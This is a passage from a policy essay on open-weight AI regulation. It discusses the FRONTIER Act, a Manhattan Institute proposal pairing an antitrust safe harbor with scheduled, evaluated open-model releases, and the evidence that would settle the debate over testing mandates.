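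The FRONTIER Act, a bill sponsored by the Democrat Trahan and the Republican Obernolte, would bring rules like California's to the federal level, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. In his early reading, only an under-secretary of commerce could enforce the law, states would permanently lose the power to pass their own rules, and developers would not have to reduce catastrophic risk below any fixed level.

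Mowshowitz also argues that a law exempting every open model could not prevent catastrophic misuse, because anyone could publish a model no matter what the government learned about it. This is a good argument against a blanket exemption, but it does not show that any particular testing law would work.

### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

The Manhattan Institute proposes a deal instead of a universal mandate. US laboratories want an antitrust safe harbor, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats without being accused of colluding. In return, laboratories that accepted it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute's *New Policy Memo* credits the proposal to Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer.

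Antitrust protection could be valuable enough to attract companies. According to an article in Just Security, antitrust rules are so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rivals directly about security problems. A company could decline the protection, but accepting it would make testing mandatory.

Gupta and his co-authors acknowledge that the range of suitable models is narrow. A model has to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose a company's intellectual property. That range could disappear if open models became so capable that any competitive model would be dangerous to release.

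The schedule would also put pressure on the evaluator to approve a new model, because companies and customers would be expecting it by a certain date. The deal would be safer if a failed test automatically postponed the release and the company kept its legal protection.

This proposal could do more for ordinary users than for potential victims of attacks. If it gave businesses a well-tested American model at a competitive price, many might choose that model over one that is easier to hijack. CAISI found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model it tested. But an attacker could keep using the least restricted model available, which could come from a developer that never joined the deal.

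### What evidence should change minds

Opponents of mandates should reconsider if investigators trace a serious attack to a downloaded model whose developer skipped a standard test that would have revealed the danger. An uplift study of an open-weight model with its refusals removed could provide evidence before such an attack. If the model helped novices a lot, limited harm in the past would offer little reassurance.

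Supporters of mandates should reconsider if nearly all capable developers, including those in China, published results from tests on altered weights before release for several generations of models without being legally required to. Results from OpenAI or Meta alone would not be enough, because the weakest-developer argument is about the companies that do less.

Europe could provide evidence for either side. Researchers could compare similar models just above and below the computing threshold for the AI Act's evaluation duties. If developers tested the larger models no more thoroughly, or kept them off the European market, the case for a mandate would be weaker. If testing improved and developers kept releasing models there, fears about the burden would be harder to justify. Outsiders could make this comparison only if the EU's AI Office published at least anonymised results.
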